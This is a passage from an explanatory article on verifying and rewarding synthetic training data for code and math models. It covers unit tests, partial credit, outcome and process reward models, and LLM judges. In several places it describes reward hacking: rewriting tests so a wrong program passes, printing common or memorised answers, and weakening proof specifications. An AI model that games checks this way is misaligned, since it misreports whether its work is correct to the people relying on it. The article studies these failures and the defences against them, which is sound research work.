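CodeRL used execution to train the model, whereas AlphaCode and CodeT used it only to choose among finished programs. A program received a reward of −1.0 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1.0 if it passed them all. A second network, an early relative of the outcome reward model, learned to predict which of these four outcomes a program would have. The trained model solved just over 2% of the APPS problems with one sample per problem and more than 20% with a thousand, the best results at the time.

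### Llama 3 and the repair loop

Meta used execution to produce training data on a much larger scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models improved when trained on data from a larger model, but that training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own output didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Meta therefore ran the generated code, so that the model would learn from output that had passed an outside check.

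The model first wrote problem descriptions, using random code snippets as inspiration to vary the topics, and then wrote solutions. A parser and a linter checked each solution for errors without running it. Next, the model wrote unit tests, which Meta ran with the solution in an isolated container. If anything failed, the model received the problem, the faulty solution and the error output, and tried again. Only dialogues that passed every check entered the dataset. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision.

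This produced about a million dialogues, out of more than 2.7 million synthetic code examples. Another 1.2 million taught skills such as explaining, documenting and debugging code. Meta used a language model's quality scores to select those, because running the code is less useful for judging an explanation.

The repair loop saves examples that plain rejection sampling would discard, and these are probably harder than average. But after a failed test, the model could change either the program or the test, so it could get a wrong program accepted by rewriting the test to match. Meta says that its checks only approximate correctness. It reports no separate score for the execution-checked data in its account of the pipeline, so it is unclear how much the tests contributed.

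### Tests for problems that have none

Luo and colleagues wanted stricter standards for reinforcement learning, where the model may train on the same tests repeatedly. They found that popular coding datasets were too easy for their 14-billion-parameter model or had flawed or missing tests. They assumed that each problem's official solution was correct and kept the problem only if that solution passed every test. They also required at least five tests per problem, because with fewer, the model tended to recognize common test inputs and print memorized answers.

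Removing duplicates left 24,000 problems. DeepSeek had fine-tuned a model on R1's output, and training that model on these problems raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, from 53.0% to 60.6%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 60.9% at its low setting. The trained model's AIME score also rose, from 69.7% to 73.8%, although this training included no math. The coding gain depended on letting the model write long answers. With answers limited to about 16,000 tokens (word fragments), the trained model scored 45.6%, below the original's 50.2%.

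Official solutions exist only for problems that people have already set. For new ones, a model can write the question, the solution and the tests, and developers can keep all three if the solution passes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *KodCode*, assembled 447,000 questions this way. They allowed extra attempts at difficult questions, because discarding every question after one failure would leave mostly easy ones. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CODESCALER*, note that KodCode's tests also had to exercise every branch of the solution. But a solution that overlooks a special case has no branch for it, so the tests can cover every branch and still miss the error.

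Passing the tests also proves little if the solution and the tests are based on the same misunderstanding. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* found that model-written and expert-written tests agreed little more than chance, mainly because the model-written tests missed cases. KodCode provided many problems with tests, but Luo and colleagues found them too easy to be useful for their model.

Comparing several solutions protects against errors better than relying on a single solution and its tests. *rStar-Coder* (2025) uses contest problems with known solutions to create new problems. The new problems have no official solutions, so the pipeline compares the outputs of several model-written solutions and treats agreement as evidence that an output is correct. The dataset contains 418,000 problems and 580,000 long worked solutions. Fine-tuning on it raised Qwen2.5-7B's LiveCodeBench score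 from 17.4% to 57.3% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 23.3% to 62.5%.

Those gains are far larger than DeepCoder's, but the starting models were also much weaker, and they learned a way of reasoning from the long solutions as well as correct code. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of the tests. Zhu and colleagues also note that relying on agreement tends to discard hard tests. Solutions are most likely to disagree on difficult inputs, which are also where a wrong program is most likely to fail.

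Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, went further with a pipeline called SynthSmith, in which models write every problem, solution and test. It draws on themes and techniques that GPT-4o extracted from 10,000 existing code snippets, so human work still influences the problems. Two strong reasoning models write candidate solutions $A_1, \dots, A_m$. For each test input $x_i$, the expected output is the one that most of the candidates produce:

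$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_y \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{I}\big(A_j(x_i) = y\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when a candidate's output is y and 0 otherwise. If five Fibonacci programs return 1, 1, 1, 2 and 55 for the input 2, the expected output is 1. To choose the best candidate, SynthSmith then gives more weight to tests that seem difficult, judging partly by input length, and sets aside some tests, for example half. The candidate with the highest weighted score becomes a fine-tuning example if it also does well on the tests set aside. The tests also provide rewards for reinforcement learning.

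A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 200,000 of these examples averaged 60.3% on LiveCodeBench. Reinforcement learning on another 40,000 synthetic tasks raised that to 62.9%. Wu and colleagues compare this with 57.9% for DeepCoder, which has twice as many parameters. But 57.9% matches DeepCoder's score with a 32,000-token limit, and Luo and colleagues report 60.6% with a higher limit, so the real lead may be smaller.

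The experiment also suggests why automatic tests are valuable. With 64,000 training examples, using a different problem for each gave 47.0%, compared with 45.1% for 16,000 problems with four solutions each and 44.4% for 8,000 problems with eight. Using 200,000 problems with one solution each gave 62.7%. The supply of problems with answer keys limited training in the math experiments, but that limit is much less severe if models can write both problems and usable tests.

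### All or nothing, or credit for part

Developers must decide how to reward a program that passes only some of its tests. DeepCoder gives 1 to a program that passes every selected test and 0 to any other. For problems with hundreds of tests, Luo and colleagues use the 15 with the longest inputs. They decided against awarding K/N for passing K of N tests because they expected reward hacking. A model could earn partial credit by printing the answers to known tests or by handling only the simple cases. Together AI used the same all-or-nothing rule in DeepSWE, which trains agents to fix problems in software repositories, and set a five-minute limit for the tests.

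The drawback appears when no sample succeeds, because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. Partial credit can make them differ. Suppose four programs attempt a problem with 15 tests:

| Program | Tests passed | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Share of tests passed | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.15 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.23 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.23 |
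| D | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +1.61 |

With partial credit, training favors D, which helps if D contains most of a working algorithm. But if the problem has yes-or-no answers and nine of the expected answers are "NO", D might be a program that prints "NO" every time, while B is a genuine attempt to solve the problem with a bug in it. Partial credit would then train the model to print the most common answer instead of attempting a solution.

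GRPO makes the danger worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within the group, so a program that fails most tests can influence training as much as a correct one. If one program in a group of four passes a single test and the other three pass none, its advantage is +1.73, the same as if it had passed all 15.

Some developers have given partial credit to code that doesn't pass every test. CodeRL penalized a crash less than a compile error, and Wu and colleagues used the share of tests passed as their reward. Their model improved, but they also observed reward hacking after training. Neither project ran an all-or-nothing reward in parallel, so the results don't show which kind of reward is better.

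*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a direct comparison, using formal proofs in place of tests. Each program comes with a specification that states precisely what the program must guarantee. For a function that searches a list for x, the specification might require that the returned position holds x and that no earlier position does. A program verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every possible input. It splits this into proof obligations, such as showing that a loop never reads past the end of the list. The model usually has to write annotations stating facts that the proof can use.

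The graded reward counts how many obligations the verifier can discharge, meaning prove. If a problem has $N_c$ obligations of type c and the verifier reports $e_c$ failures of that type, the score is

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\, N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

When the model writes both code and proof, guarantees about the final result have a weight of 1, and safety conditions have a weight of 0.5. A program that meets one of two guarantees and all of its safety conditions scores (0.5 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.67. A complete proof earns 2 extra points, so finishing the proof always raises the score.

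Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on DafnyBench, a collection of verified programs. In one task, annotation repair, the model received correct code and had to supply only the missing annotations. In the other, code generation, it had to write the code as well. The table gives the percentage of unseen problems on which the final program passed verification.

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
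|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Reward for obligations discharged | 76.7 | 93.5 |

The two reinforcement learning runs had the same environment, settings and number of training steps. Ma and colleagues attribute the 22.5-point difference on code generation to groups in which all eight attempts failed, since only the graded reward could rank those attempts. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the graded reward made almost no difference on annotation repair, even though the untrained model succeeded about equally often on both tasks. Perhaps the failures in code generation were concentrated on a smaller set of problems that the model never solved.

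The graded reward also has protections that a simple count of passed tests lacks. A model could make its proof easier by weakening the specification, or it could insert a statement that makes the verifier assume what the model was supposed to prove. An audit checks for both tricks and overrides the verifier's result if it finds either. A partial attempt that uses neither trick scores between 0 and 1, a program with an altered specification scores at most 0, and one that assumes its conclusion scores −2 or less. The researchers also fix the list of obligations before the model starts, so it can't earn points by adding trivial ones.

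They tried a similar reward with ordinary tests, asking the model to fix real software issues as well as write a proof. A patch earned credit for the share of failing tests it fixed, lost credit for the share of working tests it broke, and received a bonus for a complete fix. When a second model, trained on annotation repair, helped with the proofs, the share of unseen issues the model resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Without that help, it rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no statistically clear upward trend. However, the comparison with an all-or-nothing reward was on DafnyBench, so it is strong evidence for counting proof obligations, which each cover every input, but weaker evidence for counting tests, which each cover only one.

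## The case for a trained outcome reward model

An outcome reward model needs only a problem and a proposed solution, so it can score attempts at any problem a generator produces. Checking a solution any other way requires an answer key, a set of tests or a formal specification, and generators can write new problems much faster than people can supply these. A problem nobody has solved may have no answer key.

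An outcome reward model can also separate solutions that a binary check scores the same, such as the five accepted dice solutions. When every program in a group fails its tests, the model can still give a higher score to the one that seems closest to working, which gives GRPO a training signal.

Scoring code with a reward model can also be faster than running it. Zhu and colleagues, who developed the CodeScaler reward model, timed two ways of choosing among eight programs for each of 467 Codeforces problems. Having a language model write unit tests and then running them took 3.20 seconds per problem, while CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds, about a tenth as long. Writing the tests accounted for about two-thirds of the 3.20 seconds, so where tests already exist, CodeScaler is only about 3.5 times as fast.

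### The 2021 design

The method became established with Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K. A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on the dataset's human-written solutions, solved only 20.6% of the test problems with one attempt each. With a hundred attempts it solved many more, but it had no way to tell which attempts were right. The researchers trained a second model, which they called a verifier, to choose:

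1. They fine-tuned a generator on the 7,500 training problems. They stopped after two passes through the data because its solutions became less varied after that.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem. The researchers labeled a solution correct if its final answer matched the key, whatever its reasoning.
3. They trained the verifier on these 750,000 or so labeled solutions to predict the label.

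For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 new solutions and the verifier chose the one with the highest score. The generator and verifier, with 6 billion parameters each, slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a gain the researchers compared to making the model 30 times larger. However, generating 100 solutions with the small model takes over three times as much computing as generating one with the large model, even before the verifier scores them.

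The verifier predicted the label after every token, which made training slower at first than predicting only at the end but eventually gave better results. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that this encouraged the verifier to follow the reasoning instead of memorizing correct answers. With few training problems, the verifier didn't help, probably because it memorized the answers.

Accuracy improved as more solutions were sampled, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell. The researchers attributed the drop to a growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Choosing the answer by a vote among several top-scoring solutions improved results. With 100 samples, a vote among the top three to five worked best, and with 3,200, a vote among about the top 30.

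A large generator with a small verifier also did better than a small generator with a large verifier. This suggested to the researchers that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking the work thoroughly.

### How labels become scores

The training data described in *V-STaR* (2024) has the same form as Cobbe and colleagues' data. Each example contains a problem x, a sampled solution y and a label, here called r, which is the checker's verdict of 1 or 0. The reward model, with parameters φ, turns x and y into a number $s_\phi(x,y)$. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts that number into a probability between 0 and 1. Binary cross-entropy then penalizes the model for giving the actual label a low probability:

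$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\,r \log \sigma\big(s_\phi(x,y)\big) - (1-r)\log\big(1-\sigma(s_\phi(x,y))\big)$$

If the model gives a solution a 0.9 probability of being correct, the cross-entropy loss is 0.11 when the label is 1 and 2.30 when it is 0. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error instead, but found that switching to cross-entropy made little difference.

The main alternative is the Bradley-Terry loss, named after two statisticians who studied paired comparisons. It takes an accepted solution $y^+$ and a rejected solution $y^-$ to the same problem and trains the model to score the accepted one higher:

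$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\phi(x,y^+) - s_\phi(x,y^-)\big)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 2 and −1 give the same loss, about 0.05, as scores of 12 and 9. The scores can therefore rank solutions to one problem, but a 9 on an easy problem may not mean the same as a 9 on a hard one. A model trained with cross-entropy outputs a probability, which developers can compare across problems if it is accurate.

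Both losses train the model to predict the checker's verdict, which isn't always the same as correctness. Suppose a solution has a probability q of being truly correct, and the checker has a true positive rate TPR and a false positive rate FPR. If the checker's mistakes are random, the probability of a positive label is

$$P(r = 1) = \text{TPR}\cdot q + \text{FPR}\,(1-q) = \text{FPR} + J q$$

where J is the difference between the two rates. With the dice checker's rates of 5/6 and 0, a solution that is certainly correct would score 0.83. Random mistakes would compress the scores but leave the ranking intact, as long as J is positive.

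Checkers make systematic mistakes, and a reward model trained on their labels can spread those mistakes to problems the checkers never graded. If a checker often rejects "0.5" when the answer key says "1/2", the reward model may learn that decimal answers are usually wrong and give low scores to correct solutions on new problems. If unit tests never cover a special case, the model could similarly learn that handling the case doesn't matter.

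### Four uses in generating data

Suppose a reward model scores the eight dice solutions as follows. The scores are invented, and the last column applies GRPO's formula to them.

| Samples | Final answer | Reasoning | Score | Score at least 0.8? | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | sound | 0.90 | yes | +0.45 |
| 1 | 1/2 | "a sum is either even or odd" | 0.70 | no | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | sound | 0.90 | yes | +0.45 |
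| 1 | 7/12 | fluent but miscounts | 0.95 | yes | +0.66 |
| 1 | 7/12 | miscounts | 0.20 | no | −2.53 |

This reward model avoids both of the string matcher's mistakes. It gives the decimal answer full credit and ranks the bad argument below the good ones. No label marks the argument as bad, but a reward model could learn to give it a lower score if similar arguments led to wrong answers on other problems. However, the model also gives its highest score to a wrong solution, and the damage depends on how developers use the scores.

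Best-of-N would keep only the fluent miscount. Thresholding, which keeps every solution above a chosen score, would keep five sound solutions and the wrong one. Raising the threshold usually leaves less data and fewer errors, but here a threshold of 0.92 would leave only the wrong solution. Applying one threshold to a whole dataset also requires scores that are comparable across problems, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee.

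Score-weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\, \mathbb{I}(a_i = a)$$

If the program treats "0.5" and "1/2" as equal, 1/2 gets 5.20 and 7/12 gets 1.15. Developers could use 1/2 as a provisional answer key and train only on the solutions that reach it. One overrated solution has little influence on the vote, but voting doesn't help when most solutions share the same mistake.

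The fourth use is as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training would reinforce the fluent solution with the miscount more than any sound solution. Bradley-Terry scores work well for this purpose because GRPO compares each solution only with others for the same problem.

### A reward model for competition math

In *AceMath*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia applied the 2021 recipe to harder problems and more varied solutions. They started with 350,000 problems and sampled solutions from 14 language models, so that the reward model would recognize many kinds of mistakes without favoring one model's writing style. The final dataset had 356,000 problems with six solutions each, some correct and some wrong. They used the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over every pairing of a correct solution with a wrong one.

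The labels came from comparing each solution with an answer written by GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini was wrong, a solution with the same wrong answer counted as correct. The checker also rejected some correct answers written in unusual notation. To reduce these false rejections, the researchers first scored the solutions with an existing reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B. They drew wrong examples from the solutions with the lowest scores and correct examples from those with the highest. For their 7-billion-parameter reward model, this raised benchmark accuracy only from 67.07% to 67.41%.

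The benchmark gave each method eight solutions to choose from, drawn at random from 64 solutions generated by eight different models. The table shows average accuracy over seven math datasets.

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| General-purpose reward models (four tested) | 61.32–62.84 |
| Most common answer | 64.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 68.46 |
| AceMath's 72-billion-parameter reward model | 69.53 |
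| A perfect judge | 77.21 |

AceMath's reward model closed a little over a third of the gap between simple voting and a perfect judge. General-purpose reward models did worse than voting, so an outcome reward model seems to need training in the subject it will judge. The choice of loss function mattered less, and cross-entropy reached 68.66% at the larger size. With more training data, smaller reward models kept improving on GSM8K but improved little on college-level datasets.

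### Replacing unit tests

*ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model for code on unit test results. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 20 tests for each question, and a stronger coding model wrote a program to check them. The researchers removed any test that this program failed, then any question with fewer than five remaining tests. This left 87,000 questions with 1.4 million tests.

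Next, they sampled 16 programs per question and paired better ones with worse ones for the Bradley-Terry loss. The better program had to pass more than 80% of the tests and beat the other by more than 40 percentage points. The worse program had to pass at least one test, because a complete failure often came from something trivial, such as a missing software package. This produced about 300,000 pairs.

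The reward model was good at choosing among finished programs. When its 32-billion-parameter version picked the best of 32 samples, Llama-3.1-8B's average score across several coding benchmarks rose from 40.9% to 49.6%. The weaker Mistral-7B rose from 24.8% to 40.6%, while the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct gained less, from 55.2% to 59.6%. The baseline scores are for a single answer per problem, generated by always choosing the most likely next token.

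Reinforcement learning produced smaller gains. Zeng and colleagues trained each of three models twice, once with scores from the 7-billion-parameter reward model and once with a reward of 1 for passing every test.

| Starting model | Before training (%) | Learned reward (%) | Unit tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
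| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

The learned reward did better only once, and the researchers suspected reward hacking. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the same reward model added 2.6 points when used to choose among 32 samples but only 0.1 when used to train the model. The comparison isn't quite fair, since best-of-32 uses far more compute per answer and the training runs were short. But training also changes the generator, so the reward model has to score programs increasingly unlike those it was trained on.

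CodeScaler was the first of these learned rewards to do clearly better than tests in reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepCoder's 24,000 problems with unit tests and saved the programs it wrote during training. The model improved throughout, so the programs varied widely in quality. They counted a program as good only if it passed every test. They also used programs written for other problems as bad examples, so that the reward model would learn to check whether the code addressed the question.

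They then trained fresh copies of the model using this learned score as the reward, without any tests. To discourage reward hacking, they gave a reward of zero to any program that didn't parse. Valid programs received ln(1 + e^s), where s is the raw score. This is always positive, so a score of −2 still gave a reward of 0.13. The table gives average scores on four coding benchmarks after training on DeepCoder's problems.

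| Reward used in training | Qwen3-8B-Base (%) | Qwen3-14B-Base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Skywork, a general-purpose reward model | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCoder's reward model | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| Unit tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

CodeScaler, a reward model trained on unit-test results, outperformed unit tests as a reward signal. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to its graded scores, which give the student something to learn from even when all the programs in a group pass or all fail. But CodeScaler's training data included test results for DeepCoder's problems, and its lead was largest there. Averaged over the two model sizes, it led unit tests by 2.9 points on DeepCoder's problems, compared with 1.7 on KodCode and 1.4 on rStar-Coder, neither of which had supplied its training data.

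The researchers also tested the main attraction of a learned judge, which is that it can use problems without tests. They added 20,000 model-written problems to DeepCoder's 24,000, and the 8-billion-parameter student's average rose from 38.56% to 39.60%. That is a small gain for nearly twice as many problems, but a reward based on unit tests would have required someone to write tests for the new problems first.

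CodeScaler therefore gets more use out of tests, but it still depends on them for its labels. When a version was trained on results from KodCode's weaker tests, its student scored 11.58% on Codeforces problems, compared with 15.95% for a student of the original. Looser labels, which counted a program as good if it passed more than 70% of its tests, lowered the DeepCoder average from 38.56% to 37.94%. Even when the original version ranked the programs in a group, its top choice was correct only 79.8% of the time.

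### Judges that reason before they score

AceMath's and AceCoder's reward models are scalar scorers, which read the problem and solution once and use a final layer to turn the model's internal state into a number. A generative judge is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. On the dice problem, it could list the outcomes, count 18 even sums out of 36 and conclude that 7/12 is wrong, whereas a scalar scorer can't write out these steps. Developers can also change a generative judge's instructions without retraining it, or show it a reference answer if they have one. However, they lose much of the speed advantage, because the judge writes a long text for every solution.

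Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues at Meta compared the two kinds of judge in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026). They trained a student model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 math problems whose answers were too complex for a rule-based checker to compare reliably. To build their best judge, they had the student write 16 solutions per problem and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, label each one correct or incorrect. They then trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on about 19,000 of these examples, giving it a reward of 1 whenever its score matched the label. The student later trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning, guided by this judge.

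None of the judges in the table saw a reference answer while training the student. The scores are averages over five math competitions.

| Judge | Student's score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 35.20 |
| AceMath's 7-billion-parameter scalar scorer | 36.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning first | 35.67 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning first | 38.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning first | 41.29 |
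| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 41.88 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on other models' solutions | 40.41–41.08 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the student's solutions | 43.41 |

The best judges were much larger than the scalar scorers, which accounts for some of the difference. But Qwen3-1.7B judged its own solutions better than a scalar scorer four times its size did, which suggests that written reasoning helps too. Written reasoning isn't sufficient, since Llama-3.1-8B also reasoned and barely improved the student.

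Training the judge helped only when it learned from the student's own solutions. This is called on-policy training, where the policy is the model that reinforcement learning updates. Judges trained on other models' solutions became better at judging those solutions, but students trained with these judges did worse than the student trained with an untrained Qwen3-32B as judge. The judge also had to be stronger than the student. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own work, the student's score fell from 38.84% to 37.79%.

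The trained judge also compared well with an answer key. When the training problems were a separate set with easily checked answers, the student trained with the judge, which did not see the key, scored 41.18%, while the student trained with Math-Verify, which used the key, scored 39.63%. The gap is small for an average over five short competitions, but there is no sign that the lack of a key hurt the student. The researchers note that a judge can also spot errors in the reasoning. On the harder-to-check problems, the student trained with Math-Verify reached only 35.67%.

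Large developers have adopted generative judges too. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with a generative one that follows written criteria when training DeepSeek-V4, and that Kimi K2 and K3 were also trained with language models as judges. Such judges extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no exact checker. DeepSeek's earlier objection was to neural reward models in reasoning tasks, where it could use rules instead.

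Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work at the company FuturixAI, question whether a judge has to write out its reasoning. Theirs, built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers the question "is the final answer correct?" with a probability after reading the solution once. They ask the question with the two options in each order and average the results, because language models tend to favor options in certain positions. They then calibrate the probability, p, so that about 80% of the solutions scored 0.8 are in fact correct:

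$$r = \sigma\big(a \log\tfrac{p}{1-p} + b\big)$$

Only a and b come from labeled math data, which consists of 1,024 solutions written by models other than the student. The rest of the judge's ability comes from its original training and from general training in choosing between options, so it needs far fewer labels than AceMath's reward model did.

With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH test set. An otherwise identical run rewarded with the answer key reached 76.9%. Reinforcement learning can improve Qwen models even when the rewards are random, so Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained the model with random rewards, and it gained only 0.65 points. The judge's average calibration error was 0.074, about half the 0.141 of the same Qwen model without the added training.

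The judge did less well when training used only the 1,758 problems that the student usually failed. The student reached 74.1% with the judge and 75.3% with the answer key, a difference within the noise. The judge had become overconfident on these problems, giving the student's solutions an average 28% probability of being correct when only 17% were.

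## The case for judging the reasoning as well as the answer

Answer keys, unit tests and outcome reward models all use the final result as their standard. A solution that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning, such as the "either even or odd" argument on the dice problem, can therefore earn as much reward as a sound one, and the student learns to imitate both. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) write in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that reasoning errors are harder to remove than wrong answers, which a simple program can find and discard.

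Rejecting a solution also gives the student little information, especially on a hard problem where most attempts fail, because the mistake could be anywhere. A process reward model can indicate that the first four steps were fine and the fifth was wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) believe this precision explains why step labels worked better than answer labels in their experiments.

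### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared several ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They trained one version on the dataset's human-written solutions. For another version, they put five worked examples in the prompt, then trained the model repeatedly on its own solutions that reached the right answer, much as in STaR. They also trained two reward models to choose among 96 samples per problem. The outcome reward model was trained on whether each final answer was correct, and the process reward model on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

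Annotators then read solutions to 200 problems that each model had answered correctly and looked for errors in the reasoning.

| Training data | Solution chosen by | Wrong answers (%) | Correct answers with a reasoning error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Own solutions with correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
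| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Own solutions with correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Own solutions ranked highest by an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |

With majority voting, models trained on the two kinds of data got nearly the same share of answers right, but the one that learned only from answers reasoned worse. In one solution, it calculated that someone uses six face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled the six to get the correct two-day total of 12.

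The last row weakens the objection, at least for outcome reward models. That model was trained without step labels, yet its reasoning errors fell to 5.5%. The outcome reward model's predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. It had learned to check steps, probably because recognizing a valid step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned against generalizing from this, because in grade-school math a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. They also found that answer-based training did little harm to a model that had already learned from human solutions. Its rate of reasoning errors went from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is within the noise.

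At OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. Annotators marked each step of a GPT-4 model's solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, and usually stopped at the first negative one. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had wrong answers but high scores from their current reward model, since each contained a mistake the model had missed. In a simulation, this was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

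Their process reward model estimates the probability $p_t$ that step t is correct. To score a solution with T steps, it multiplies the estimates:

$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

For the miscounted dice solution, the model might give 0.98 to "there are 36 equally likely outcomes", 0.15 to "21 of them give an even sum" and 0.95 to "so the probability is 7/12". The product is 0.14, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score. Length also lowers the score, since fifty steps at 0.98 each give only 0.36.

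Choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, this model found a correct answer to 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, the set now called MATH500. The outcome reward model was only slightly better than majority voting, and its disadvantage grew as the number of samples rose. But the two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a controlled test with smaller ones. All three small models saw the same solutions and differed only in their labels:

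- The answer-check model learned whether the final answer matched the key.
- The whole-solution model learned whether the large process reward model accepted the entire solution.
- The step model learned the large model's verdict on each step.

The step model did best at every amount of data. The whole-solution model beat the answer-check model because answer checking labels a solution as good even when it reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. The step model did better still because its labels also marked where the mistakes were. Lightman and colleagues thought the whole-solution model was the fairer comparison for the step model, because MATH arguably has more correct answers with flawed reasoning than other domains would.

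The advantage also held on 234 questions from recent science and math exams, where the large process reward model reached 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. However, all these tests graded the chosen solution by its final answer, and no generator was trained on the rewards. The results show that judging the steps helps to select correct answers, but not whether a model trained on those rewards would reason better.

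### How often right answers rest on bad reasoning

Mang and colleagues give the most detailed count for harder problems. They collected 680 solutions to 170 competition problems from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with an answer-based reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated a list of ways bad reasoning had led to right answers. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training then checked the solutions and revised the list.

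| Failure | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Finds 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the problem asks for numerator plus denominator | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule holds for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After confused working, writes the correct x = 1003 with no justification | 21 |
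| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that maximizes the area | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the problem asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these failures are more serious than others. A teacher might take off one mark for dividing by x, but a miracle step leaves out the essential part of the argument. To see where the miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other failures. They suspect that the model had memorized answers in pretraining and jumped to them when its derivation failed, though the evidence is only a correlation.

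The annotators also judged 859 solutions with correct answers, some from this model and some from a second one trained with a different reward. They found flaws in 14% of the solutions on MATH500, 41% on AIME 2024, 45% on AMC 2023 (an easier high-school contest) and 53% on OlympiadBench. Larger models from 2025 had the same problem. On 32 questions that the small model had only ever solved through flawed reasoning, GPT-5 gave 29 correct answers, 4 of them with flawed reasoning, and o4-mini gave 25, 12 of them with flawed reasoning, though its terse solutions were hard to judge. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) found a similar rate of flawed reasoning on 146 olympiad-type problems. Models answered 117 correctly, and human checkers accepted the reasoning in only 49.6% of those.

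Wang, Wang and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026). They ran several models on MATH500, had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each solution with a reference solution, and found that cases where the answer and the reasoning disagreed were extremely rare. They attribute this to math problems having so many possible answers that bad reasoning hardly ever reaches the right one. When models had to pick the better of two responses, where a guess succeeds half the time, 20 to 30% of the correct verdicts came with flawed critiques.

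### Why the estimates disagree

Difficulty explains much of the gap. Let s be the probability that a model solves a problem soundly, and g the probability that an unsound attempt reaches the right answer anyway. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning is

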